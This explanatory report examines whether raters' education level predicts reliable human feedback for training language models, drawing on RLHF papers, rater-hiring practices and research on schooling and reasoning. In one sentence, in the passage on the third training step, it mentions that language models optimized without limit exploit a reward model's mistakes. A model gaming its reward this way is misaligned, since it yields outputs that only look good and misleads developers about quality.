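# Education level as a predictor of reliable human feedback for language models

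## What reliable feedback is, and why developers look at degrees

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. That training alone does not make them follow instructions or answer truthfully, so developers train them further using judgments of their outputs from people called raters. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train one model to predict the raters' judgments, then train the language model to produce outputs that the first model scores highly.

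Developers must decide whose judgments to collect. A university degree is an attractive criterion because a recruiter can check it in minutes, before the candidate has judged anything. Using it rests on three assumptions: that people with more schooling reason better, that people who reason better give more reliable feedback, and that selecting raters by degree therefore gives developers better training data. Any of these could be false even if the others are true. How to test them depends on what "reliable" means, since a rater can be reliable in one sense but unreliable in another.

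### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF starts with comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two or more outputs and picks the best one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

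In the second step developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which the rater preferred output y_w to output y_l, training pushes down the quantity

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

This quantity is small when the reward model scores the preferred output well above the other, and large when it scores them in the wrong order. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, and OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts.

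The third step trains the language model against the reward model. The language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version, because optimizing the score without limit tends to produce outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

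The training formula doesn't include who made a choice, so a careless judgment counts as much as a careful one. Suppose output A is better than output B, and a share p of raters prefer it. If the reward model can fit this pair exactly, its scores will satisfy σ(r_A − r_B) = p, so the score gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). When 90% of raters pick the better output, the gap is 2.2. If scattered mistakes lower that share to 60%, the gap shrinks to 0.4. If most raters make the same mistake and only 40% pick the better output, the gap is −0.4, and the third step trains the language model towards the worse output.

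### Repeating a judgment, agreeing on it and being right

Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. Agreement is how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item. Accuracy is how often a judgment matches a correct answer, where one exists. Developers also measure how often raters agree with experts, who are often the developers' own researchers. This approximates accuracy only as far as the experts are right.

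A rater can be self-consistent and wrong. Someone who never heard that Jacob Zuma left office in 2018 will pick him as South Africa's president on Monday and again on Friday. Suppose two raters answer ten factual questions twice, choosing each time between one correct and one incorrect output. Anna always picks the longer output, which is correct for five of the questions. Her self-consistency is 100%, but her accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Ben knows the subject but gets tired, and has an independent 80% chance of picking the correct output each time. His accuracy averages 80%, but he repeats his choice on only 68% of the pairs on average (0.8² + 0.2²). A developer who screened for self-consistency would therefore hire Anna, the less accurate rater.

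Agreement has the same weakness, because anyone who shares Anna's habit will agree with her every time. Extra raters help only if their errors are independent. The majority of three people like Ben is right about 90% of the time, but the majority of a group of people like Anna is right half the time, however large the group is.

Many prompts have no correct answer. Even when one exists, every output in a comparison may be wrong, and the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook). Which measure of reliability matters depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have some authority,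 as representatives of the population, to settle how a system should behave.

The right way to check feedback depends on the rater's role. Raters who are meant to imitate the designers can be compared with labels the designers wrote. Agreement between raters is informative when they are all trying to find the same answer, but when they represent a varied public, their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. Coyne argues that qualifications matter when raters give evidence on difficult questions, but not when they are polled for community views. The argument for degrees therefore applies mainly to feedback on questions with a factual answer. It might also apply where raters imitate the designers, if people with similar schooling judge alike, but degrees would then matter because the raters resembled the designers, not because they reasoned better.

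The published rates of agreement are modest. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters as poor, at about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When they had raters review each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two sophisticated replies. A low score can therefore reflect harder comparisons, and a developer who dropped raters for low agreement would in that case lose the people working on the most useful material.

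Ordinary raters look weakest on accuracy. Bai and colleagues observed that their raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, although the instructions told them to reward honesty and a click would have exposed the fault. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which describes DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow, reports that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether evidence supported a statement. DeepMind therefore had Sparrow display excerpts from web pages beside its claims, so that raters could check the claims without doing their own research.

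One item in Anthropic's tests of its reward models compares two replies about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admits it doesn't know. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but gives 270 as the total number of electors, when that is the number a candidate needs to win. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent reply. Researchers wrote the item by hand and it differs from the training data, so the result does not measure how often this happens. A rater who knows the subject would catch this sort of error, but a well-read rater in another field might not.

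### Noise, and the two meanings of rationality

Researchers who model raters' choices often write the probability of a preference as

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))).

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards, meaning how good the two outputs are on some assumed scale, and β is the rationality coefficient. It states how strongly a rater favours the better of two options. With β at zero the rater chooses at random however large the gap; as β grows, the rater picks the better output almost every time. Liu and colleagues give the standard form used in RLHF, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which has no β in it and so in effect assigns every rater a β of 1. (Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter for something unrelated, the strength of the penalty in the third training step.)

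The table shows how often a rater picks the better output at two values of β.

| Gap in reward, r_A − r_B | β = 0.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 65% |
| 1 | 62% | 95% |
| 2 | 73% | 99.8% |

Even the rater with the high β does little better than chance on a close pair, and the two raters differ mostly when the gap is wider. Under the formula, a rater with a higher β is also more self-consistent. At a gap of 1, if each choice is an independent draw, the rater with β = 3 makes the same choice twice 91% of the time and the rater with β = 0.5 only 53% of the time.

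A rater's β, however, is defined only relative to a reward that the analyst has assumed. Anna's β is zero if the reward is correctness and very large if it is length. A rater who reliably prefers what the analyst counts as worse has a negative β, and a thoughtful rater with unusual tastes looks like a noisy one. Doubling β and halving all the rewards also leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so researchers must fix the scale of the rewards before they can estimate β from choices. They can then estimate β for individual raters and even select raters by it.

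"Rationality" in this literature means low noise relative to an assumed reward. Psychologists instead call a person rational if they follow the rules of logic and probability, and they test rationality with problems scored against those rules. A test might check whether someone judges two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

Good reasoners don't always give reliable feedback, and people who give reliable feedback aren't always good reasoners. A tired logician may click almost at random and have a β near zero. Someone who fails every probability puzzle may still consistently pick the clearer of two emails, because that task depends on a sense of tone. Patience and attention to wording help with both logic problems and careful comparisons, so it is reasonable to expect some connection. But the second assumption behind the degree criterion, that better reasoners give more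 reliable feedback, depends on this connection being real and large enough to matter, and using the same word for both traits doesn't establish that.

### What a degree can stand for

A degree is a proxy, an easily observed trait used in place of the one a developer cares about. It can stand for at least five things. University teaching may improve how people reason. Universities also select their students, so a degree may reflect an ability its holder already had at eighteen. A degree usually brings knowledge of one subject. Finishing it takes several years of persistence with tasks that are sometimes dull, and rating also requires persistence with such tasks. A degree also reflects social background, because family money and parents' schooling affect who goes to university and who finishes.

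A degree may reflect ability, subject knowledge, persistence or background, and each has different consequences for a developer. If ability matters most, a short test would also find able people without degrees. If subject knowledge matters most, a chemistry degree should help with questions on chemistry but do little for a comparison of two cover letters. If persistence matters most, graduates would work more steadily late in a session. If the degree mainly marks background, selecting by it changes whose tastes the data reflects and may not change how accurate the judgments are.

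### How OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind chose raters up to 2022

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) advises that raters have "a qualified level of education" and cites DeepMind's requirements for Sparrow's raters as an example. Glaese and colleagues, who developed Sparrow, put more weight on preparation. Their raters worked through an interactive tutorial and had to pass comprehension checks. OpenAI and Anthropic described in detail how they selected raters, and neither required a degree.

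OpenAI has tested and trained raters itself since at least *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes a team that OpenAI hired and trained instead of using a crowdsourcing site. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They scored candidates on agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, agreement with the researchers' rankings of outputs, the quality of their written replies to delicate prompts, and which groups' sensitivities the candidates said they could recognise. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two and 6 out of 7 on the written replies, but made the final choice by judgment. Most of this is a work-sample test, in which candidates make the same kinds of judgments they would make on the job.

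It is hard to say what the test achieved. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening, and those raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. They recruited the second group to see whether the model would please people who had not helped to train it, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of screening. Screening raters for agreement with researchers also may not make them agree more with one another. Still, the two figures show no sign that it did. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, notes more generally that agreement may stay low despite screening, both among raters and between raters and researchers.

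Anthropic took a lighter approach. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well. They started with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification, which is unrelated to a master's degree. About 20 of these workers produced some 80% of the early data. The researchers read samples of their conversations, kept the writers they liked and added others from Upwork, vetted in a similar way. They did not filter on agreement or any other direct measure of the judgments. The 63% agreement they found afterwards is weak support for using good writing as a proxy for good judgment.

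Both companies surveyed their raters' education.

| Raters who answered | Number | No degree | College or undergraduate degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 | 10.5% | 52.6% | 36.8% |
| Anthropic, selected raters | 28 | 17.9% | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, general raters | 115 | 34.8% | 53.9% | 10.4% |

The rows for Anthropic leave out a few people who gave another answer or none. Most raters had degrees, although nobody had required one. A degree requirement would have removed two of OpenAI's 19 respondents and five of the 28 people Anthropic picked for priority work. Graduates made up 71% of Anthropic's selected raters and 64% of its general ones, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size with only 28 people in the smaller group.

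### The turn to professionals

By 2026 the market for raters had moved towards people with specialised occupations. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature, explains why. Chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming dependable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their field.

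Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that supplies such people, is the best-known example. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, it hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Dermatologists can earn up to $250 an hour there and poets up to $150, and the company also looks for comedians, astronomers and investment bankers. Mercor is hiring subject experts, who are raters with training or work experience in the field that the item is about. A dermatologist needs a degree to be licensed to practise, but a degree hardly matters for a comedian.

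An advanced degree does not guarantee work either. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes the workforce of Mercor and its competitors as "highly credentialed professionals", but also reports complaints from people with doctorates who could not get a contract. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Candidates have a video interview with an AI system, which, according to bianet, assesses the technical depth of their answers and uses the pace and cadence of their speech as a proxy for how logically they think.

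Checking a credential costs little, but hiring someone who holds one is expensive. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on what doctors and lawyers earn from this work, cites Mercor's own figures of $111 an hour on average for its experts and $31 for the average AI trainer. If both work at the same speed, an expert judgment costs about three and a half times as much as an ordinary one. The experts mostly write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer, rather than choose between two outputs.

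Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown, that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that he expects AI feedback to take a larger share. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. People certainly still do some of this work. The feature on 凤凰网 follows a content marketer with a graduate school background, under the pseudonym Katya. Mercor first hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria, but 凤凰网 reports that the project ended within days. In her next contract, she assessed whether a chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone in conversations with its users, many of them apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English.

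## Whether more schooling goes with better reasoning

The first assumption behind a degree requirement is that people with more schooling reason better. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as reasoning. Psychologists use rationality tests, which are problems in logic and probability, while economists check whether a person's choices are consistent with one another. In *Comparing Rationality Between Large Language Models and Humans*, Karanjai, Alsagheer and colleagues (2024) want to use the psychologists' tests on raters too, arguing that people who give a model feedback should first have shown rational judgment on relevant tasks.

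### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave four rationality tests to 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Atlanta community.

The oldest of the four is the Wason selection task. A participant sees four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and is told that each has more information on its back. The participant must choose which two cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Most people correctly pick the A, and many also pick the 4. But the 4 cannot break the rule, because the rule allows other letters to have even numbers. The right answer is the A and the 7, since an A on the back of the 7 would prove the rule false.

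In the conjunction fallacy test, participants read a description of Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist activist. They then decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second option, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two events, P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

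Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is in the first place. In one version, a researcher draws a person at random from a group of 4 men and 996 women and gives a description that sounds like a man. The person is still probably a woman. Even if the description fitted men fifty times as often as women, the chance of a man would be only 17%:

(4 × 50) / (4 × 50 + 996 × 1) = 200/1,196.

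Another version uses a medical test. Suppose 1% of people have skin cancer, and a test detects 99.5% of cancers but also comes back positive for 0.5% of healthy people. Someone with a positive result has about a 67% chance of having cancer, but many people say 99.5%. Out of 10,000 people, about 100 have cancer and nearly all of them test positive, but so do about 50 of the 9,900 healthy people.

The cognitive reflection test, which Burgoyne and colleagues describe but did not use, has a similar trap. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is five cents, because with a ten-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

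None of these problems needs much arithmetic. The hard part is noticing that the obvious answer is wrong, which the participants in Atlanta usually failed to do.

| Test | Average share correct | Share correct from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wason selection task | 7% | 17% |
| Conjunction fallacy | 33% | 50% |
| Base rates against stereotypes | 37% | 50% |

The average participant did worse than random guessing on all three. A low score therefore usually reflects a consistent mistake rather than carelessness, and adding more raters does not cancel out a mistake they share.

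### How much of this is intelligence

People who do well on intelligence tests tend to do better on these problems. Burgoyne and colleagues measured intelligence with ten tasks covering abstract reasoning, working memory and attention control. They then estimated the correlation between what the intelligence tasks had in common and what three of the rationality tests had in common, which removes much of the error in any single test. The correlation was 0.54, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so intelligence and rationality measured this way share about 29% of their variation (0.54²).

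Other estimates range widely. The British Psychological Society article *What intelligence tests miss* gives correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Ritchie (2017), reviewing a much longer battery, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, points to its correlation of 0.695 with a composite of verbal ability tests and concludes that intelligence tests already measure much of what the battery's developers call rationality. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports on research suggesting that irrational choices may simply be another sign of lower intelligence.

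Part of the spread comes from measurement, because scores on short tests depend heavily on luck, which weakens every correlation. In the Atlanta data, scores on a standard test of abstract reasoning correlated at 0.39 with the conjunction problems, 0.33 with the stereotype problems and only 0.19 with the Wason task. A recruiter who gave candidates a ten-minute test would get correlations of that size rather than 0.54.

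A more serious problem is that the tests do not all measure the same thing. The trait that Burgoyne and colleagues extracted explained 74% of the variation in the conjunction scores but only 11% in the Wason scores, so it mostly reflects reasoning about probability. On the medical problems, participants who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the correct ones. The researchers left the medical problems out of their main analysis because they could not interpret a common trait that included them, so the 0.54 describes only the tests that shared a trait they could interpret.

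One possible reason for the reversal is that the test scores answers by their distance from the correct one. In the skin cancer example, a participant who guesses 50% is 17 points off, while one who reads the question closely enough to repeat its 99.5% figure is 32 points off. The scoring may therefore have penalised people who got halfway through the reasoning. But Burgoyne and colleagues found much the same pattern with other scoring methods, so scoring may not be the whole explanation.

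### Biases that ability does not reduce

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found across seven studies that many thinking biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included the conjunction effect, a finding that seems to contradict the results from Atlanta.

The two findings are compatible because the effect can be measured in two ways. In Atlanta every participant saw both statements about Linda side by side, and anyone who knew the rule about joint events had a chance to apply it. Researchers can instead show one statement to half the participants and the other statement to the rest, then compare the average ratings. Nobody sees the comparison, so nothing prompts them to think of the rule. BPS reports that in designs of this second kind base-rate neglect, framing effects, conjunction effects and anchoring are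 all quite independent of intelligence. (Framing effects are changes in a choice when only the wording changes. Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate.)

Cognitive ability did help with some of the problems Stanovich and West studied. More able people were less prone to belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. They were also less prone to probability matching. Suppose a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, in random order. Always guessing red is right 70% of the time, but many people guess red on about 70% of the trials, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

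Intelligence probably helps people solve a problem they have already noticed much more than it helps them notice one. Burgoyne and colleagues discuss this as a difference between ability (what people can do) and disposition (what they are inclined to do). They cite a study in which measures of disposition explained only a further 3% of the variation in rationality after accounting for scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. Their own data suggest a larger role for attention. The ability to suppress an automatic response correlated with rationality at 0.49 and explained part of the connection between rationality and abstract reasoning.

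None of these correlations is with schooling. About half the people in the Atlanta sample had been to college, but the analysis relates rationality to mental abilities, not education. The economists' work bears more directly on the question.

### Who makes consistent choices

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between two accounts in 25 problems, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed from problem to problem. A random draw, with equal chances, decided which account would pay out, at €0.25 per point.

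The researchers did not judge how much risk anyone should take. They checked only whether all 25 choices could have come from one stable set of preferences. Take a simplified case with two problems:

| | Most points available in X | Most points available in Y | Choice (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100 | 50 | (20, 40) |
| Problem 2 | 50 | 100 | (40, 20) |

In problem 1 the participant chose (20, 40) when (40, 20) would have used only 80% of the budget (40/100 + 20/50 = 0.8), which implies a preference for (20, 40). In problem 2 the participant chose (40, 20) when (20, 40) would have used only 80% of the budget, which implies the opposite preference, so no stable preference fits both choices.

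The score, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest number e for which the contradictions disappear when each budget is multiplied by e, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1 and the person in the example scores 0.8. The average in the Dutch experiment was 0.881.

Participants with a vocational college or university education scored 0.026 higher than those with the least schooling, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, occupation and household. The standard error was 0.011, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.004 to 0.048. The middle group, with pre-university secondary education or senior vocational training, scored 0.009 higher than the least-schooled group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

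The gap of 0.026 between the most and least educated groups is about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average), which the paper's results on wealth imply was about 0.13. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the most educated group would outscore a random person from the least educated group about 56% of the time. The gap for age was about twice as large, with people over 65 scoring 0.051 below those under 35. The analysis holds income constant, and since education raises income, this may hide part of the effect of schooling.

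Consistency is also a weak test of reasoning. Someone who put every point into account X, whatever the exchange rate, would score a perfect 1, even though this is a poor strategy when the accounts are equally likely to pay and X is often the expensive one. Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score that also penalises putting more points into the more expensive account. On this measure, the gap between the highest and lowest education groups was 0.060, with an interval of roughly 0.025 to 0.095. Education may therefore be more closely related to avoiding plainly bad options than to consistency.

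Among households with similar income and education, wealth was 15% to 19% higher when the person managing the finances was one standard deviation more consistent in the experiment. Education level therefore misses differences in consistency that are related to wealth.

### Whether schooling is the cause

A degree would predict reasoning ability whether universities improve people's reasoning or select people who already reason well. But if universities only select for it, someone who left school at 18 because they couldn't afford university may reason as well as a graduate who started with the same ability, and a developer who requires a degree gains nothing by turning that person away.

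Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. They included only studies that used one of three designs intended to separate the effect of teaching from selection.

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year of education | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with more and less education, allowing for an earlier intelligence test | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
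| People affected and unaffected by a change in compulsory schooling | 2.1 | 0.9 to 3.2 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |

The intervals were calculated from the published standard errors. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so even the smallest estimated gain would be worthwhile if it accumulated over several years.

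The 5.2-point estimate has little bearing on the effect of a degree. The children were about ten years old on average when they took the tests, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that followed children into adulthood. The gains were also largest on tests of material that schools teach directly. Reforms of compulsory schooling give better evidence of cause, since pupils do not choose when a law changes. One of the studies used a Norwegian reform that added two years of compulsory school in the 1960s and reached different municipalities at different times. Each extra year added about 3.7 points to the affected men's scores on the military's intelligence test. But such a reform changes the schooling only of people who would otherwise have left early, and its effect on them may be quite different from the effect of a university course on someone who would have stayed anyway.

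The comparison that controls for earlier intelligence covers the whole range of education, including university, but it is also the most exposed to selection. A test at age 12 measures ability imperfectly, so people who stayed in education may have had an advantage that the test missed, and this may explain some of the 1.2-point gain. In these studies, the gain per year of education also fell with age, from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. The reform studies showed no such decline.

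Together, the three designs make it hard to argue that selection explains all of the gains. Checks for missing unfavourable studies lowered the estimated gains somewhat but did not eliminate them. We still don't know whether the gains keep adding up year after year, or whether they reflect better thinking in general or skill at particular kinds of test. Both questions matter for judging what a degree indicates. The studies also measured intelligence, which overlaps only partly with rationality.

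### England and Malawi

Two studies looked at the effect of schooling on decisions directly and reached different answers.

In 1972 England raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for everyone born from September 1957 onwards. *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce, 2019) surveyed 2,700 people born within 36 months of that cutoff. The participants made 25 choices involving risk, with real money at stake. The reform had raised their education, qualifications and income, but the researchers found no effect on their decisions or the quality of those decisions.

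This is good evidence against a large effect, but it cannot exclude a small one. With 1,350 people on each side of the date, the difference between the two groups' average scores would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. If one person in four stayed at school longer because of the law, the estimated effect on those people would be four times the difference between the groups, with a standard error four times as large. The 95% interval for the effect of an extra year would then extend roughly 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, even before allowing for other changes between birth years. The reform studies of intelligence imply a much smaller effect. Two IQ points are 0.13 standard deviations, and if a gain in intelligence carried over to rationality at the rate of 0.54 found in Atlanta, the effect on reasoning would be about 0.07, which a study of this size would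 usually miss.

The reform also provides little evidence about university. *Education, Dietary Intakes and Exercise*, which uses the same reform, shows a clear jump in the share of people who stayed until 16 and no large change in the share leaving at 17. The reform kept teenagers who would have left at the first opportunity in school for an extra year, and most of them still left soon afterwards.

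The positive result comes from a randomized trial in Malawi, in which Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and his colleagues supported students' education and later tested the quality of their economic decisions. *Education improves economic rationality, study finds* (D'angelo, 2018) reports Kim's conclusion that education can improve economic rationality. Because the support was assigned at random, students who received it and students who did not should have been alike at the start, so selection cannot explain a later difference between them.

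The two studies might differ for several reasons without either being wrong. English pupils in 1972 already had about ten years of schooling, and an eleventh may add less than an extra year does in a country where many children leave much earlier. The English participants were also decades past school when they made their choices, so any gain could have faded. Besides adding lessons, support for a student's education may ease money worries at home or change what the student expects from the future, and either could affect decisions. The trial therefore shows that the whole programme worked, but not that the teaching was responsible.

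Results can also depend on the outcome measured. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob cite work by Davies and colleagues in which a higher school-leaving age did raise IQ. School might well improve test performance without changing how people divide money between risky accounts. If so, the English result would count against the first assumption only for economic choices.

### What people study, and what they already believe

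An average across all graduates may hide large differences between fields of study, because several of the rationality tests depend on teachable rules. Burgoyne and colleagues give the example of multiplying the probabilities of two independent events, and psychologists call such rules "mindware". A statistics student uses base rates every week, while a student of French literature may never encounter them. If so, a degree would improve reasoning mainly when it taught the relevant rules, and a short course in probability might improve answers to the Linda problem as much as a three-year degree in another field. The studies of choices and school reforms cannot test this because they compare amounts of schooling, not fields of study.

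The case for education looks weakest on political questions. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favourably when they support one's own opinion. Researchers can measure it by giving supporters and opponents of a policy the same argument and comparing their ratings. Stanovich and West found that myside bias, among other biases, was unrelated to cognitive ability.

That finding concerns ability, so it doesn't settle whether education might help by exposing students to opposing views or do harm by giving them more material with which to defend a position. It does rule out the simple argument that graduates must be fairer judges of political answers because they are more intelligent. A disposition to consider views that conflict with one's own may be a better guide, though a diploma does not record it. Burgoyne and colleagues cite research in which students who scored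 higher on this trait, called actively open-minded thinking, were also better at judging the quality of arguments about everyday situations, even compared with students of similar ability.

### The size of the link

If schooling correlates with intelligence at 0.5 and has no other connection with rationality, the 0.54 correlation between intelligence and rationality found in Atlanta implies a correlation of 0.27 between schooling and rationality. On this rough estimate, if a recruiter split the population in half by education, a random person from the more educated half would reason better than a random person from the less educated half about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Dutch experiment, which measured education directly but compared people of similar income and age, gave about 56%.

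The part that schooling itself causes is probably smaller. At 1.2 IQ points a year, four years of university would add about 5 points, or a third of a standard deviation. If that carried over to rationality at the same rate of 0.54, the gain would be about 0.17 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that the yearly gains add up and extend beyond the skills a course teaches, and neither is certain.

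These figures apply to probability problems that give all the relevant facts. For framing, anchoring and myside bias, the same multiplication gives a result close to zero, because these biases barely correlate with intelligence. A rater who prefers an answer because of its wording, or because it supports their political opinions, is making one of these errors.

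## Two studies of raters' rationality and their feedback

The second assumption behind a degree requirement is that people who reason better give more reliable feedback. Researchers at the University of Houston ran the two most directly relevant studies. In 2024 they compared the rationality test scores of people with master's degrees with those of a more mixed group. In 2025 they gave ten graduates a rationality test and then had them mark a language model's answers. Neither study tests the degree requirement itself, because participants in the first gave no feedback to a model and the second had no participants without degrees for comparison.

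### Master's degrees and the Linda problem

Karanjai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether ChatGPT reasons as well as people do. They sent it 350 automated queries drawn from three rationality tests: the Wason selection task, the conjunction fallacy test and problems that set base rates against stereotypes. They compared its scores with those of two groups of people. The first was 300 people from Georgia Tech and Atlanta. The details of this group match those in the published study by Burgoyne and colleagues, including five unusually high Wason scores kept in the data. For the second group, they distributed 50 online questionnaires aimed at people with master's degrees.

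| Test | Atlanta, as reported in 2024 | Atlanta, original data | Online, master's degrees | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | 33.7% | 33% | 46% | 28% |
| Base rates against stereotypes | 56% | 61% | 60% | 50% |

Burgoyne and colleagues published the share of correct answers on each of their eleven stereotype problems. These shares average 61% across all eleven and 37% across the six where the stereotype points away from the base rate, so the 56% is puzzling because it matches neither. Karanjai and colleagues describe their own test as having eleven questions, so 61% looks like the right comparison. Against that figure, the people with master's degrees did no better than the Atlanta group.

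The Wason results are even harder to use. Karanjai and colleagues single out this task as one where scores improved, but they give no separate score for the online group in the text. They also write that some individuals scored between 4% and 15%, but in the original data those figures are the success rates on the hardest and easiest problems.

That leaves the conjunction fallacy, where the online group scored 12 points higher, though there is some doubt about this test too. The researchers' table of examples illustrates the fallacy with a problem about who may ride a roller coaster, which is actually a Wason problem. The mistake may be only in the table, but if the online questionnaire had the same mix-up, the 46% would not measure the conjunction fallacy.

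Taken at face value, a gap of 12 percentage points on a seven-question test is less than one extra correct answer per person. Like the Atlanta group, the people with master's degrees scored below the 50% that random guessing would give.

### How much of the gap could be chance

Karanjai and colleagues report no measure of how widely scores varied and no statistical test, and they do not state how many of the 50 questionnaires came back. A rough estimate is still possible. Conjunction scores in the original Atlanta data had a standard deviation of 0.28, on a scale where 1 means every answer correct. If the online scores varied as much, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

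0.28 × √(1/n + 1/331),

where n is the number of people who replied online and 331 is the size of the original Atlanta sample. The table applies the same spread to both tests.

| Online replies | Standard error | 95% interval, conjunction gap | 95% interval, base-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 4 to 21 points | −4 to 12 points |
| 25 | 5.8 points | 1 to 24 points | −7 to 15 points |
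| 15 | 7.4 points | −2 to 27 points | −10 to 18 points |

With a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.3, the standard error for 50 replies would be 3.8 or 4.6 points. If everyone replied, chance is unlikely to explain the conjunction gap, although the true difference could be small or large. Chance could explain the gap if only 15 people replied.

The base-rate gap of 4 points could be due to chance in every row of the table. Scores on this test probably varied less than the table assumes, since nearly everyone in Atlanta got five of the eleven problems right. But even with a standard deviation of 0.15 and 50 replies, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 8.5 points, which includes zero. This calculation also uses the 56% figure, which doesn't match the original data.

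### What else differed between the groups

Education was one of several differences between the groups. The Atlanta participants answered the conjunction problems in a laboratory, during a two-hour session that also included a memory task, a set of number series and 486 trials in which they named the colour of a printed word. People answering at home could take a break first or look up the answer. The Linda problem is one of the best known in psychology, and some people with master's degrees will have seen it in a lecture.

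The groups also differed in age and language. Everyone in the Atlanta group was between 18 and 35, with an average age of 24.5, and had learned English before the age of five. Karanjai and colleagues selected the online group by education instead, so it may have included older people and people reading the problems in a second language. Reading in a second language would tend to lower scores, so some of the differences between the groups may have worked against the online group.

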